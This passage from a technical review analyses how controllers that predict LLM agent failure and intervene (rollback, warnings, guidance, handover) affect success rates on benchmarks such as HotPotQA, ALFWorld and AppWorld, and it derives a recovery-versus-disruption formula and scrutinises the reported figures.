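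OMCE is a contextual bandit, a method that learns by trial which option gives the highest reward in each situation. It describes each task with nine numbers, x, which measure things like how closely the stored material matches the task and how well that material has worked before. Each option a has its own weights θ_a, and its predicted reward is x·θ_a. The controller adjusts these predictions so that it keeps trying options it has little data on, then picks the option with the highest adjusted value and uses the result to update that option's weights. Older results gradually count for less because the stored material keeps changing. None of these steps needs an extra call to a language model.

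Zhao and colleagues tested OMCE on conversation, general reasoning, programming exercises and SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software projects. On SWE-bench Verified, the closest of these to the usual agent tasks, OMCE raised GPT-5.2's first-attempt success rate from 52.8% without any memory to 64.8%.

Almost none of that gain came from learning when to use the memory. Always adding past records gave 64.2%, always using guidance gave 64.4%, and a hand-written rule gave 64.0%. OMCE fixed two more bugs out of 500 than the best of these. Always adding both records and guidance from the memory OMCE had built lowered success to 48.8%, below the result with no memory. With Kimi-K2.5, OMCE scored 48.8%, slightly below the 49.2% without memory.

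The learned choice mattered more in conversation, where GPT-5.2's success rate was 67.4% with OMCE and 63.7% with the better of the two fixed policies. The rate with OMCE fell to 61.9% when Zhao and colleagues stopped the controller from learning halfway through. OMCE requires a success or failure signal after every task, which many real deployments can't provide. It also learns only from the current task's result, so it doesn't credit new guidance for improving later results.

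## Why accurate failure prediction can lower success

Min and colleagues' process reward model predicted failure fairly well but picked worse moments for help than random selection did. In a more drastic case, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for *The Intervention Paradox* that separated failing from successful attempts very well on held-out tasks. When they let it intervene, one agent's success rate dropped by about 26 percentage points. They explain the drop by accounting for what interventions do to attempts that would have succeeded anyway.

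### Recoveries and disruptions

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks twice, once alone and once with a controller. Each task then falls into one of four groups:

| | Fails with the controller | Succeeds with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | A | C (recoveries) |
| Succeeds alone | B (disruptions) | D |

The failure rate p is the share of tasks the agent fails alone, (A + C)/N. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that are recovered, C/(A + C), and the disruption rate d is the share of the agent's solo successes that are disrupted, B/(B + D).

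The agent succeeds on B + D tasks alone and on C + D with the controller, so the success rate changes by (C − B)/N. Since C = prN and B = (1 − p)dN,

Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when p(r + d) > d, or

p > d/(r + d)

If interventions recover and disrupt at equal rates, they help only an agent that fails more than half of its tasks.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had derived an equivalent equation for models that revise single answers, and its GSM8K results show that revision can lower a capable model's accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 23.9% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 3.2% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it had so few wrong answers to fix. Llama-3-8B spoiled 8.3% of its right answers but fixed 44.9% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%.

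If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, interventions that rescue a fraction r of its failing attempts and ruin a fraction d of its successful ones raise the success rate only when 0.05r > 0.95d, so d must be less than r/19. Interventions that rescue a quarter of the failing attempts therefore lower the success rate if they ruin more than about 1.3% of the successful ones. Perfect interventions would raise it by five percentage points.

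The critic's accuracy affects the formula through r and d. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separates it out, again for revised answers. When this is applied to a controller, r is the share of failing attempts it interrupts, multiplied by the share of those that the interruption repairs. d is the share of successful attempts it interrupts, multiplied by the share of those that the interruption damages. If a controller never interrupts a successful attempt, d is zero and it can't lower the success rate.

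That standard is hard to approach when the critic checks every step. For the same 95% agent, suppose an interruption repairs 30% of failing attempts and damages 30% of successful ones. A controller that catches 80% of the failures can then interrupt at most 4.2% of the successes before it lowers the overall success rate. If it checks ten steps per attempt and its false alarms are independent, that limit allows a false alarm on about 0.4% of steps.

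### The experiments

Vasudev and colleagues built their critic by fine-tuning a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 7,636 steps from agents working on HotPotQA and GAIA. They labelled each step with the final result of its attempt. On 21 held-out tasks, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that a random step from a failed attempt got a higher failure score than one from a successful attempt 94% of the time.

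When the predicted probability of failure exceeds 0.6, the controller intervenes in one of two ways. "Rollback" undoes the latest action, restores the environment and lets the agent try again. "Append" lets the action stand and adds a message telling the agent that the action may lead to failure and that it should reconsider. The message doesn't identify any mistake. Each attempt has a limit of 15 actions and three interventions.

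They tested both interventions with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, which they computed by dividing the critic's internal scores by a constant T, fitted separately for each agent. This division doesn't change the ranking of steps, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold. For GLM-4.7, T was 8.81, so a calibrated probability of 0.6 corresponds to a raw probability of about 0.97.

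The table gives success rates in per cent for the agent alone and for the best and worst of the four combinations.

| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
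| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

MiniMax-M2.1's losses on the two question-answering benchmarks are far too large to be chance. The smaller changes are less certain, because the experiment could reliably detect only changes of at least about 5 points on HotPotQA, with 100 tasks run three times each, and about 12 points on GAIA, with 30 tasks. GLM-4.7's results are therefore compatible with no effect.

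Vasudev and colleagues attribute GLM-4.7's resilience partly to calibration, which cut its interventions from 2.50 to 0.73 per task, while MiniMax-M2.1's barely changed (2.78 to 2.71). But on HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 did just as well with uncalibrated probabilities, and with rollback it matched its baseline exactly. The number of interventions can't explain that, so the researchers' other explanation, that the two agents respond differently to interruption, fits better.

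On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax-M2.1's attempts that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, because the agent kept retrying until it ran out of steps. The size of its drop in success may therefore depend on the 15-action limit. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in self-correction. On tasks where models often gave answers that a program couldn't read, changes in readability affected measured accuracy more than changes in the answers themselves.

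The published recovery and disruption figures do not all match the main results. By one account, interventions rescued 12% of MiniMax-M2.1's failures and disrupted 7.3 tasks for every one they rescued. This fits the HotPotQA results, with about 4 of the model's 36 failures per 100 tasks recovered and about 32 successes disrupted, for a net loss of about 27. But the pooled HotPotQA and GAIA counts for GLM-4.7 list 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would be a gain of 14 points, while the main results show no gain on either benchmark.

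On ALFWorld, the largest gain was 2.8 percentage points, or about 17 more successes in 606 attempts, by Qwen-3-8B with raw probabilities and the appended warning. The reported p-value is 0.014, but this was the best of four variants, and if the p-value is uncorrected, multiplying it by four to account for them gives 0.056. The other two agents' success rates changed by about a point in either direction, despite the paper's claim that no intervention lowered performance on ALFWorld.

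These agents are also very weak for ALFWorld, which small trained agents now almost solve. The limit of 15 actions may partly explain their poor results, since even the successful knife run needed 16. So the only evidence here that intervention helps when failure is common comes from agents doing badly on an easy benchmark, and capable agents on hard tasks may respond differently.

A high failure rate doesn't by itself mean that intervention will help. Qwen-3-8B failed 81% of GAIA tasks, and no intervention helped it. In another test, it had to write each software patch in a single answer, with no chance to act on feedback. It failed 90% of those tasks, and neither intervention raised its success rate. The test had only 30 tasks, so it could have missed a small benefit, but the formula also predicts no benefit when r is close to zero.

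### The pilot test

Before switching a controller on, Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring p, r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. The operator should use the controller only if p exceeds d/(r + d) by a safe margin. In their own pilot, Qwen-3-8B attempted 50 ALFWorld tasks, with p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The threshold is

0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 0.82

which is below the failure rate, so the controller should help. The formula gives a gain of

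0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045

or about 4.5 points, and the pilot's measured gain with rollback was 4.7.

The match doesn't confirm anything, because both numbers come from the same attempts and the formula only rearranges the counts. The published rates are consistent with three runs of each task, in which the agent alone succeeded 16 times and failed 134 times, and the controller produced 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions. In that case, d would be estimated from only the 16 successes. If the controller had no effect, a split at least as favourable as 16 to 9 would occur about 11% of the time.

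The full run of 202 tasks is a better test than the pilot. Rollback raised success by at most 2.1 points, from 5.8% to 7.9%. (The text repeats the pilot's 4.7 as if it applied to the full run.) The agent failed more often than in the pilot, and with that higher failure rate and the pilot's r and d, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points. The pilot's values therefore correctly predicted that rollback would help but overestimated how much.

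A disruption rate of 56% also includes some failures due to chance. An agent that samples its actions at random will sometimes fail a task on its second try that it solved on its first, even with no controller involved. If Qwen-3-8B had the same 11% chance of success on every ALFWorld task, a second unaided run would fail 89% of the tasks that the first had solved. Chance produces as many apparent recoveries as disruptions on average, so it doesn't bias the net change, but it makes r and d overstate the controller's effect. A pilot with two unaided runs of each task would show by how much.

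A pilot of this size is much better at detecting large drops in success. A controller that lowers an agent's success rate by 26 points would lose about 13 of the 50 tasks, which would be hard to miss. Vasudev and colleagues see the test's main value in showing when to leave a controller off. The test can do little more than that for a very capable agent, because an agent with a 95% success rate would fail only two or three of the 50 tasks, too few to estimate r reliably.

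### Harm in the first two steps

Every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues found came from a task that the agent had solved on its own within its first two steps. On HotPotQA, agents often know the answer without searching. One question asked which star of "Roseanne" appears in "Scream 2", and Qwen-3-8B immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened, so the agent started a search, which triggered another intervention. This continued until the agent ran out of steps without submitting an answer.

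Such cascades were common. In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, 78 attempts had three or more interventions. The agent alone answered 58 of the questions correctly, so at least 36 of those 58 must have had three or more interventions.

An agent that already has the right answer can only do worse by changing it, and at the first step it still has its whole step budget in which to make mistakes. The critic also has the least information then, having seen little more than the question and one action. If the first action is a mistake, the agent may be about to fix it anyway. In the attempts that Duan and colleagues studied, agents that visibly noticed an error usually did so about one step after making it.

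The 100% figure may partly reflect when these agents succeed. If nearly all of an agent's correct answers come in the first two steps, nearly all disruptions will fall there too, however harmful later interventions are. Vasudev and colleagues don't report how many successes came that early. They also tried allowing interventions only after step 5, which should have protected the early answers, but Qwen-3-8B still scored 53.0% on HotPotQA, compared with 57.0% without interventions. Either late interventions also do some harm or the four-point gap is noise.

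They advise against intervening in the first two steps, but their ALFWorld results suggest that early intervention can be useful. When they allowed only late interventions, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 5.8% of the time with the warning, the same as without intervention, and 4.3% with rollback, so the whole gain had come from early interventions. Household chores can't be finished in one or two steps, so intervening that early can't disrupt a finished answer.

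### What the critic's accuracy measured

A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can still repeatedly interrupt its agent on most of the questions the agent can answer. This is partly because AUROC measures only ranking, so it can be high even when a threshold of 0.6 flags far too many steps. The critic also has several chances to raise a false alarm during each attempt.

Another part of the explanation may be that the critic's predictions reflected how hard a task was more than whether a particular attempt was failing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two software tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within either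 task, its AUROC is 0.50 because every run gets the same score.

In large collections of coding attempts, too, a predictor can get a high AUROC by recognizing which tasks are hard, even if it can barely tell successful runs of a task from failed ones. In the two single-model collections where the share was reported, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the AUROC were between different tasks. On a third collection, a predictor that knew only how often each agent failed each task reached 0.945. When successful runs were compared only with failed runs of the same task, the early monitors scored only about 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. Scores improved later in the attempt, in one collection from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten.

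Vasudev and colleagues' critic may have learned task difficulty, though it wasn't tested for this. There is good reason to suspect that it did, because every step in an attempt carried the same label and the held-out test contained only 21 tasks. If it did, the critic was much better at predicting which tasks were hard than which attempts would fail. That would weaken the paper's broader claim, because a critic that could identify failing attempts would interrupt fewer successful ones.

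Such a critic may be hard to build. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied 17 agents and found that stronger agents' failures were harder to predict within a task. The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest agent and below 0.50 for the two strongest. In simulations with recorded coding attempts, stopping doubtful runs early helped only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the token budget. *Last Step Matters* (2026) likewise concludes that an agent's uncertainty early in a long research task can't predict failure.

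Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibration Is Not Control* that even a perfect estimate of the risk of failure doesn't show whether intervening would help.

### Larger critics, other thresholds and simple rules

Vasudev and colleagues tried several changes to test whether their setup explained the result. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the small one. Its AUROC was 0.905 with the same training settings and 0.927 in the best of four configurations. They suspect that the training data limited performance because it covered few tasks. They ran no interventions with the larger critic, so the experiment doesn't show what a better critic trained on more data would do.

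Changing the threshold didn't help either. On HotPotQA with rollback and calibrated probabilities, Qwen-3-8B scored between 43% and 54% at six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, always below the 57.0% it scored on its own. The best threshold was 0.7, but the differences between neighbouring thresholds mean little, because a threshold of 0.6 gave 51% in this sweep and 54.7% in the main experiment.

They also compared the critic with rules that need no model. All of these results are for Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA with rollback:

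| When the controller intervenes | Success % |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0 |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3 |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7 |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0 |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0 |
| When the critic's probability exceeds 0.6 | 51.0 |
| When the critic's probability exceeds 0.7 | 54.0 |

The critic at 0.6 beat equally frequent random interventions by two points in this experiment, or by nearly six if its score from the main experiment is the better estimate. Its timing probably helped, but the fixed rule of waiting until after step 5 to intervene did about as well.

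Changing the wording of the warning had mixed effects. When the agent's own model wrote a longer message about the flagged action, Qwen-3-8B rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57.0% baseline, while MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Qwen-3-8B scored 52.0% when the append intervention included no message, although this should have left the agent unaffected. Unless removing the message changed something else, that five-point gap from the baseline is roughly how much these scores vary by chance. MiniMax-M2.1's further drop of 12 points is harder to attribute to chance and shows that more elaborate feedback can make disruption worse.

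### Perfect prediction and second attempts

Vasudev and colleagues calculated the most that better prediction could achieve, which is the success rate from intervening only in attempts that would otherwise fail. They compared this with running the agent twice and always keeping the better attempt. The table gives success rates on HotPotQA in per cent.

| Agent | Alone | Intervening only in failures | Better of two attempts |
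|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 64.7 | 68.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 75.0 |

The paper's text and tables give different figures for this comparison. In the text, keeping the better attempt gains 11 to 17 points and beats perfectly targeted intervention by 6 to 11 points. In the tables, the gain is 6.7 to 11.0 points and the lead is 2.0 to 7.0. The table figures are probably correct because they appear in two separate tables.

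Intervening only in attempts that would otherwise fail gives the same result as keeping the better of one unaided attempt and one attempt with the controller. The comparison therefore shows that, on tasks the agent had failed, a fresh unaided attempt succeeded more often than an attempt with interventions. For Qwen-3-8B, a fresh attempt turned failure into success on about 11 tasks in 100, compared with about 8 for an attempt with interventions.

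Vasudev and colleagues conclude that when disruptions outnumber recoveries, running several attempts and choosing among them is often a better use of computation. However, the table's results were calculated as if the choice were perfect. When one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed, the critic chose the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. An agent also can't run a task twice if its actions have lasting effects, such as buying the wrong product.

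The paper also concludes that better prediction has a low ceiling, but this conclusion depends heavily on how little its interventions helped. With perfect targeting, d is zero and the gain is p·r. For Qwen-3-8B, dividing the maximum gain of 0.077 by the failure rate of 0.43 gives a recovery rate of about 18%. The intervention behind that rate only undid an action and let the agent try again. Help that rescued half of the model's failures would raise the ceiling to more than 21 points, which is one reason to train critics to give useful advice.

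Stronger agents have gained much more from better help. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents on ALFWorld a diagnosis and suggested next actions, at a step chosen by a monitor trained on the measured effects of intervening. Success rose from 74.5% to 82.6% for Gemma-4-31B and from 52.5% to 71.1% for Qwen3.6-35B. Even intervening once in every attempt, without predicting failure, raised the Qwen agent's success to 69.0%.

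## Learning the measured effect of an intervention

A failure predictor estimates only the chance of success without help, which is one side of the metareasoning rule. In a simulator, researchers can measure both sides by replaying an attempt up to some step and then running it to the end with and without help. A controller can then learn to predict the difference in score. Li and colleagues used this method to build VoS (Value of Steering), the monitor that produced their ALFWorld gains.

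### Intervening at every step

Two agents with open weights, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, each attempted 258 AppWorld tasks, 274 ALFWorld tasks and 400 WebShop tasks. Li and colleagues replayed each of these 1,864 trajectories up to every step except the last, inserted one message, let the agent run to the end and recorded the new score. They did this with four kinds of help:

- Reflection: the agent's own model assesses its progress towards the goal.
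- Critic feedback: a critic checks the work in a copy of the environment and proposes a corrected action, or stays silent if it finds no problem.
- A stronger model: DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes the next action, and the agent carries it out.
- Memory-based guidance: the agent's model reads the attempt alongside a note about failures on training tasks, then writes a diagnosis and up to three next actions.

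The result is a table of about 82,000 continuations. If S(τ) is the score of the original trajectory τ, and τ^{m,t} is the trajectory that results from giving help m after step t, the effect of the help is

Δ_m(τ, t) = S(τ^{m,t}) − S(τ)

A successful attempt already has the maximum score, so its Δ is zero or negative. In ALFWorld, where a failed attempt scores 0, a failure's Δ is zero or positive. The table therefore records both recoveries (positive Δ) and disruptions (negative Δ). AppWorld counts an attempt as a success only if it passes every automatic test, but VoS trains on the share of tests passed, so interventions that nearly work get partial credit.

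### Detecting failure and finding the useful step

VoS bases its decisions on 14 uncertainty signals, computed at each step from the probabilities that the agent's model assigns to words. Some signals measure how probable the output was under the model. Others measure how widely the model spread probability over alternatives, or how much the output depended on the context. One signal, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its step was right.

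A classifier that used all the signals was moderately good at detecting failure in finished AppWorld attempts, with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But the signals that best separated failed from successful attempts were not the ones that best identified the helpful steps within a failed attempt. When Li and colleagues ranked the signals by each ability, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen.

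P(True) shows the difference most clearly. It was among the worst failure detectors for Gemma and slightly worse than chance for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.44. Yet it was the most consistent predictor of where help would work across both agents and all four kinds of help, though a weak one. For memory-based guidance, the median correlation between how it ranked the steps and how they ranked by measured effect was only 0.15, and no other signal did better.

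Finding the agent's first mistake doesn't solve the problem either. In the AppWorld attempts that help could rescue, a judge usually placed the first error in the last third of the attempt, while the most useful steps for intervening were in the middle. Help also improved results less at steps the judge called incorrect than at steps it called correct. A controller that waits for a visible error may therefore intervene when the agent has too little time left or has already committed to a plan that went wrong earlier. However, a judge that notices errors late would produce the same pattern.

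The best step at which to intervene also depends on the kind of help. Across the four kinds, which attempts could be rescued correlated moderately, at 0.17 to 0.66, but the rankings of steps within an attempt correlated at only 0.02 to 0.19. Some of that disagreement must be noise, because each entry in the table comes from a single continuation.

### Predicting the effect and limiting the damage

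VoS learns a separate function f_m for each kind of help. Its input x_t describes each signal at step t in relation to the rest of the attempt, for example by its rank among all the steps, and also includes the step number. Training minimises the squared error

L = Σ_τ (1/N_τ) Σ_{t<N_τ} ( Δ_m(τ, t) − f_m(x_t) )²

plus a penalty on complexity. N_τ is the number of steps in the trajectory, and dividing by it gives long and short attempts equal weight. Both failed and successful attempts are in the training data, so the function also learns where help does harm.

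VoS has two modes. In offline mode it waits until the agent finishes, without seeing the score, and looks for the step with the highest predicted effect:

t* = argmax_{t<N} f_m(x_t)

If f_m(x_{t*}) is at least a threshold θ, VoS restores the environment to step t*, gives the help and lets the agent continue. Otherwise, it accepts the finished attempt. In online mode, VoS sees only the steps so far and intervenes at the first step from step 3 onwards where the predicted effect reaches θ. The offline function is a set of small decision trees, and the online one is a linear regression.

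The threshold θ depends on a harm budget α, the share of successful attempts that VoS may disturb. For each successful training attempt, Li and colleagues find the highest effect predicted at any step by a model that was not trained on that attempt. They set θ so that only a fraction α of these maxima exceed it. They try budgets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and keep the one that gives the highest score on the training tasks.

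The budget limits how often the controller interrupts, but not how much damage each interruption does. On AppWorld, helping Qwen at a random step of a successful attempt lowered the score by as much as 0.32 on average, depending on the kind of help. Qwen succeeds on 65.5% of tasks, so with a 10% budget, damage of that size would lower the overall score by about 0.02 (0.655 × 0.10 × 0.32). The controller improves the overall score only if it gains more than that by rescuing attempts that would otherwise fail.

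The budget is also not guaranteed to hold, because Li and colleagues retrain the function on all the training attempts after setting the threshold, which can shift its predictions, and because new tasks may differ from the old ones. *Learn then Bet* (2026) proves limits on the probabilities of false alarms and missed failures that hold with finite training data. On a set of software bugs, its monitor reduced a small coding agent's token use by 34%, with a false-alarm rate of 13.6%.

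### An invented example

Suppose an agent fails the knife task in six steps. For each step, the table gives an invented prediction of how much memory-based guidance would raise the score if given after that step.

| Step | Action | Offline prediction | Online prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to countertop 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Take the knife | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Go to countertop 1 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
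| 4 | Put the knife down | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 5 | Repeat the "put" command | 0.09 | 0.16 |

There are 20 successful training attempts, and their highest predicted effects, in descending order, are 0.20, 0.17, 0.13 and so on. A budget of 10% allows two of the 20 to trigger help, so the threshold must be between 0.13 and 0.17. This example uses 0.15 for both modes, although in practice each mode has its own threshold.

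Offline, the highest prediction is 0.31, at step 3, above the threshold. VoS restores the game to the point where the agent has walked to countertop 1, still holding the knife. The guidance might point out that the knife is dirty and suggest going to the sink.

Online, VoS waits after step 3, because 0.11 is below the threshold, and intervenes after step 4. By then, the agent has to pick the knife up again before washing it. A 30% budget might lower the threshold to 0.10. VoS would then intervene after step 3, but it would also intervene in six of the 20 successful attempts.

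The offline mode can compare all the steps before choosing one, but it needs an environment that it can restore.

### Gains over the unmodified agent

VoS uses memory-based guidance in the main experiment. The table shows success rates (%) for AppWorld and ALFWorld, and the average score out of 100 for WebShop. "Always" means intervening once in every attempt, at a step Li and colleagues chose using the training tasks.

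| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | Always | VoS offline | VoS online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Gemma | 69.0 | above 69.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld | Qwen | 65.5 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 74.5 | 76.6 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 52.5 | 69.0 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop | Gemma | 66.7 | 68.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| WebShop | Qwen | 62.5 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

VoS did better than the unmodified agent in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. The gains range from 1.0 to 25.9 points. Qwen's two results on ALFWorld account for almost half of the total gain, and the average without them is 4.9 points.

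The smallest gains could easily be due to chance. Each AppWorld test used 129 tasks, so Qwen's gain of about one point amounts to one or two tasks. Li and colleagues repeated the test on ten random splits, but all ten drew on the same 258 tasks and the same recorded continuations. They also chose the settings of both regressions on the training halves of those splits. Nearly every test task was in the training half of some other split, so the AppWorld results are probably slightly too good. They did no such tuning on the other two benchmarks.

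Intervening in every attempt also helped in five of the six combinations of agent and benchmark, but it lowered Qwen's score on AppWorld by 9.9 points. VoS's main advantage over that policy is avoiding such losses. Raising VoS's harm budget to 100%, so that it intervenes almost every time, reduced its gain in nine of the 12 settings.

VoS also beat the best of five other uncertainty-based triggers in 11 settings, but some of its lead came from giving the agent better help. AUQ, which intervenes when the agent rates its own confidence as low, scored 68.1% on AppWorld with Gemma offline when it triggered reflection and 72.2% when it triggered memory-based guidance, 1.2 points below VoS.

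The kind of help made a large difference within VoS too. The next table shows Gemma's gains in points when Li and colleagues trained a monitor for each kind. "Mixed" means the monitor picked the kind with the highest predicted effect at each step.

| Help | AppWorld offline | AppWorld online | ALFWorld offline | ALFWorld online | WebShop offline | WebShop online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-based guidance | 4.5 | 4.6 | 10.7 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
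| Reflection | 0.8 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Critic feedback | 2.2 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Stronger model | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Mixed | 3.5 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

In five of the six columns, choosing among the four did worse than always using memory-based guidance. A likely reason is that the highest of four noisy predictions is often the one with the largest error.

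One intervention per attempt produced most of the benefit. In further runs on AppWorld with Gemma, Li and colleagues allowed up to five interventions per attempt. For every method that improved results, the first intervention alone gave at least 70% of its best gain.

### Subtracting the effect of a second try

Some of these gains come just from rerunning part of the task. The agents always chose their most likely next word, so a rerun should be identical, but tiny numerical differences between runs can change a word and then everything after it. A monitor that mostly restarts failing attempts will benefit from these changes, whatever its message contains.

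Li and colleagues therefore also rewound each attempt to the same step, let it continue with no message, and subtracted any change this produced. On ALFWorld, the offline gain fell from 10.7 to 5.0 points for Gemma and from 25.9 to 17.3 for Qwen, so more than half of Gemma's offline gain came from getting a second try. The online gain fell from 8.1 to 4.9 points for Gemma and from 18.6 to 15.7 for Qwen.

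On AppWorld, Gemma's gains rose slightly, to 5.2 points offline and 5.1 online. Qwen's were 1.4 offline and −0.1 online, so online guidance had no measurable benefit for Qwen there. VoS was still the best method in 10 of the 12 settings after the subtraction.

An agent can make a second try without any advice, so the cause of a gain can matter even to an operator who only wants more completed tasks. On ALFWorld, a monitor that learned only where to rewind gained 9.4 points offline with Qwen and 4.6 with Gemma.

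### What the training target contributes

To test whether the measured effect was worth the trouble of collecting it, Li and colleagues kept the monitor the same and changed only what it learned to predict. These are the success rates in per cent for Gemma on AppWorld, where the agent alone reached 69.0%:

| What the monitor learned to predict | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the attempt failed | 69.3 | 72.5 |
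| Whether help raised the score, yes or no | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| Whether a judge called the step correct | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Chance of success without help, from rollouts | 71.4 | 72.1 |
| Measured effect of help | 73.4 | 73.6 |

The third and fourth targets are the usual labels for process reward models (PRMs). Offline, a monitor trained on the measured effect scored about two points higher than monitors trained on these labels, and about four points higher (roughly five tasks in 129) than one trained on the failure label. With failure labels, the monitor can't learn which step to return to in this mode, because every step of an attempt gets the same label.

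Online, all the targets were within 1.5 points of each other, which is less than the variation between splits. The online rule acts at the first step above the threshold, so ranking the steps correctly probably matters less. This comparison covers only one agent and one benchmark, and on its own it is modest evidence for the labels that take more resources to produce.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger difference on ALFWorld with two older and smaller agents, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their controller can let the agent continue, permanently hand the task to an expert, or quit. Success scores 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with 0.05 subtracted for a handover and 0.01 for each further step. They replayed attempts up to selected steps and recorded the result u_a of taking each option a from there.

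When the controller can quit as well as hand over, the risk of failure isn't enough to choose between them. Suppose two attempts each have an 80% chance of failing, so continuing either is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 (ignoring the penalty for steps). An expert would complete the first 90% of the time, so handing it over is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.75, but would complete the second only 10% of the time, so handing that one over is worth −0.85. The controller should therefore hand over the first attempt and quit the second.

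Zhang and colleagues measured each controller's regret, the average gap between the best option's value and the value of the option the controller chose:

R = (1/n) Σ_i [ max_a u_a(h_i) − u_{π(h_i)}(h_i) ]

Here h_i is the i-th test state and π(h_i) is the controller's choice there. Every controller in the table below uses the same 26 features and the same type of model. All but the last also use the same search for thresholds on a single predicted number, while the last uses its own decision rule, which compares two predictions. The first column is for the main test, with two states per task, and the second is for a test with six evenly spaced states per attempt. Lower values are better.

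| What the controller learned to predict | Main test | Six states per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Value of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether a handover succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Value of a handover minus value of continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Value of a handover | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both values separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Changing only the training target from failure to the value of a handover cut regret by more than four fifths in the main test. The difference between the value of a handover and the value of continuing, the kind of target VoS uses, did somewhat worse here because it doesn't show when quitting is best. If a handover is worth −0.5 and continuing is worth −0.9, a handover is better by 0.4, but quitting is better than either. The difference is enough for VoS because VoS has no option to quit.

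Better-calibrated probabilities would not have closed the gap. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, a handover was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of state were mixed all along the scale. Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agent's own confidence score with a standard method that changes the scores but not their order. This cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret at exactly 0.318.

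These offline tests flatter the idea of intervening, because the expert was ALFWorld's built-in planner, which can solve most tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the expert and a limit of 20 steps:

| Policy | Success % | Failure % | Quit % | Handed over % | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 24.0 | 76.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 40.0 | 60.0 | 0 | 100 | −0.391 |
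| Controller using the failure score | 37.3 | 36.0 | 26.7 | 48.0 | −0.146 |
| Controller trained on measured outcomes | 45.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 | 35.0 | 0.020 |

The controller trained on measured outcomes succeeded more often with fewer handovers. It even beat handing over every task, so it must have let the small agent finish some tasks that GPT-5.4 could not finish within the limit.

The online result is harder to interpret than the offline one. The better controller differed in more than its training target, because it also read all 26 features directly instead of a single score. Its average value was barely above the −0.010 it would have earned by quitting every task after one step, partly because the scoring counts failures as heavily as successes. Given that low value, the 45% is not evidence of a useful household agent.

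### One signal with opposite meanings

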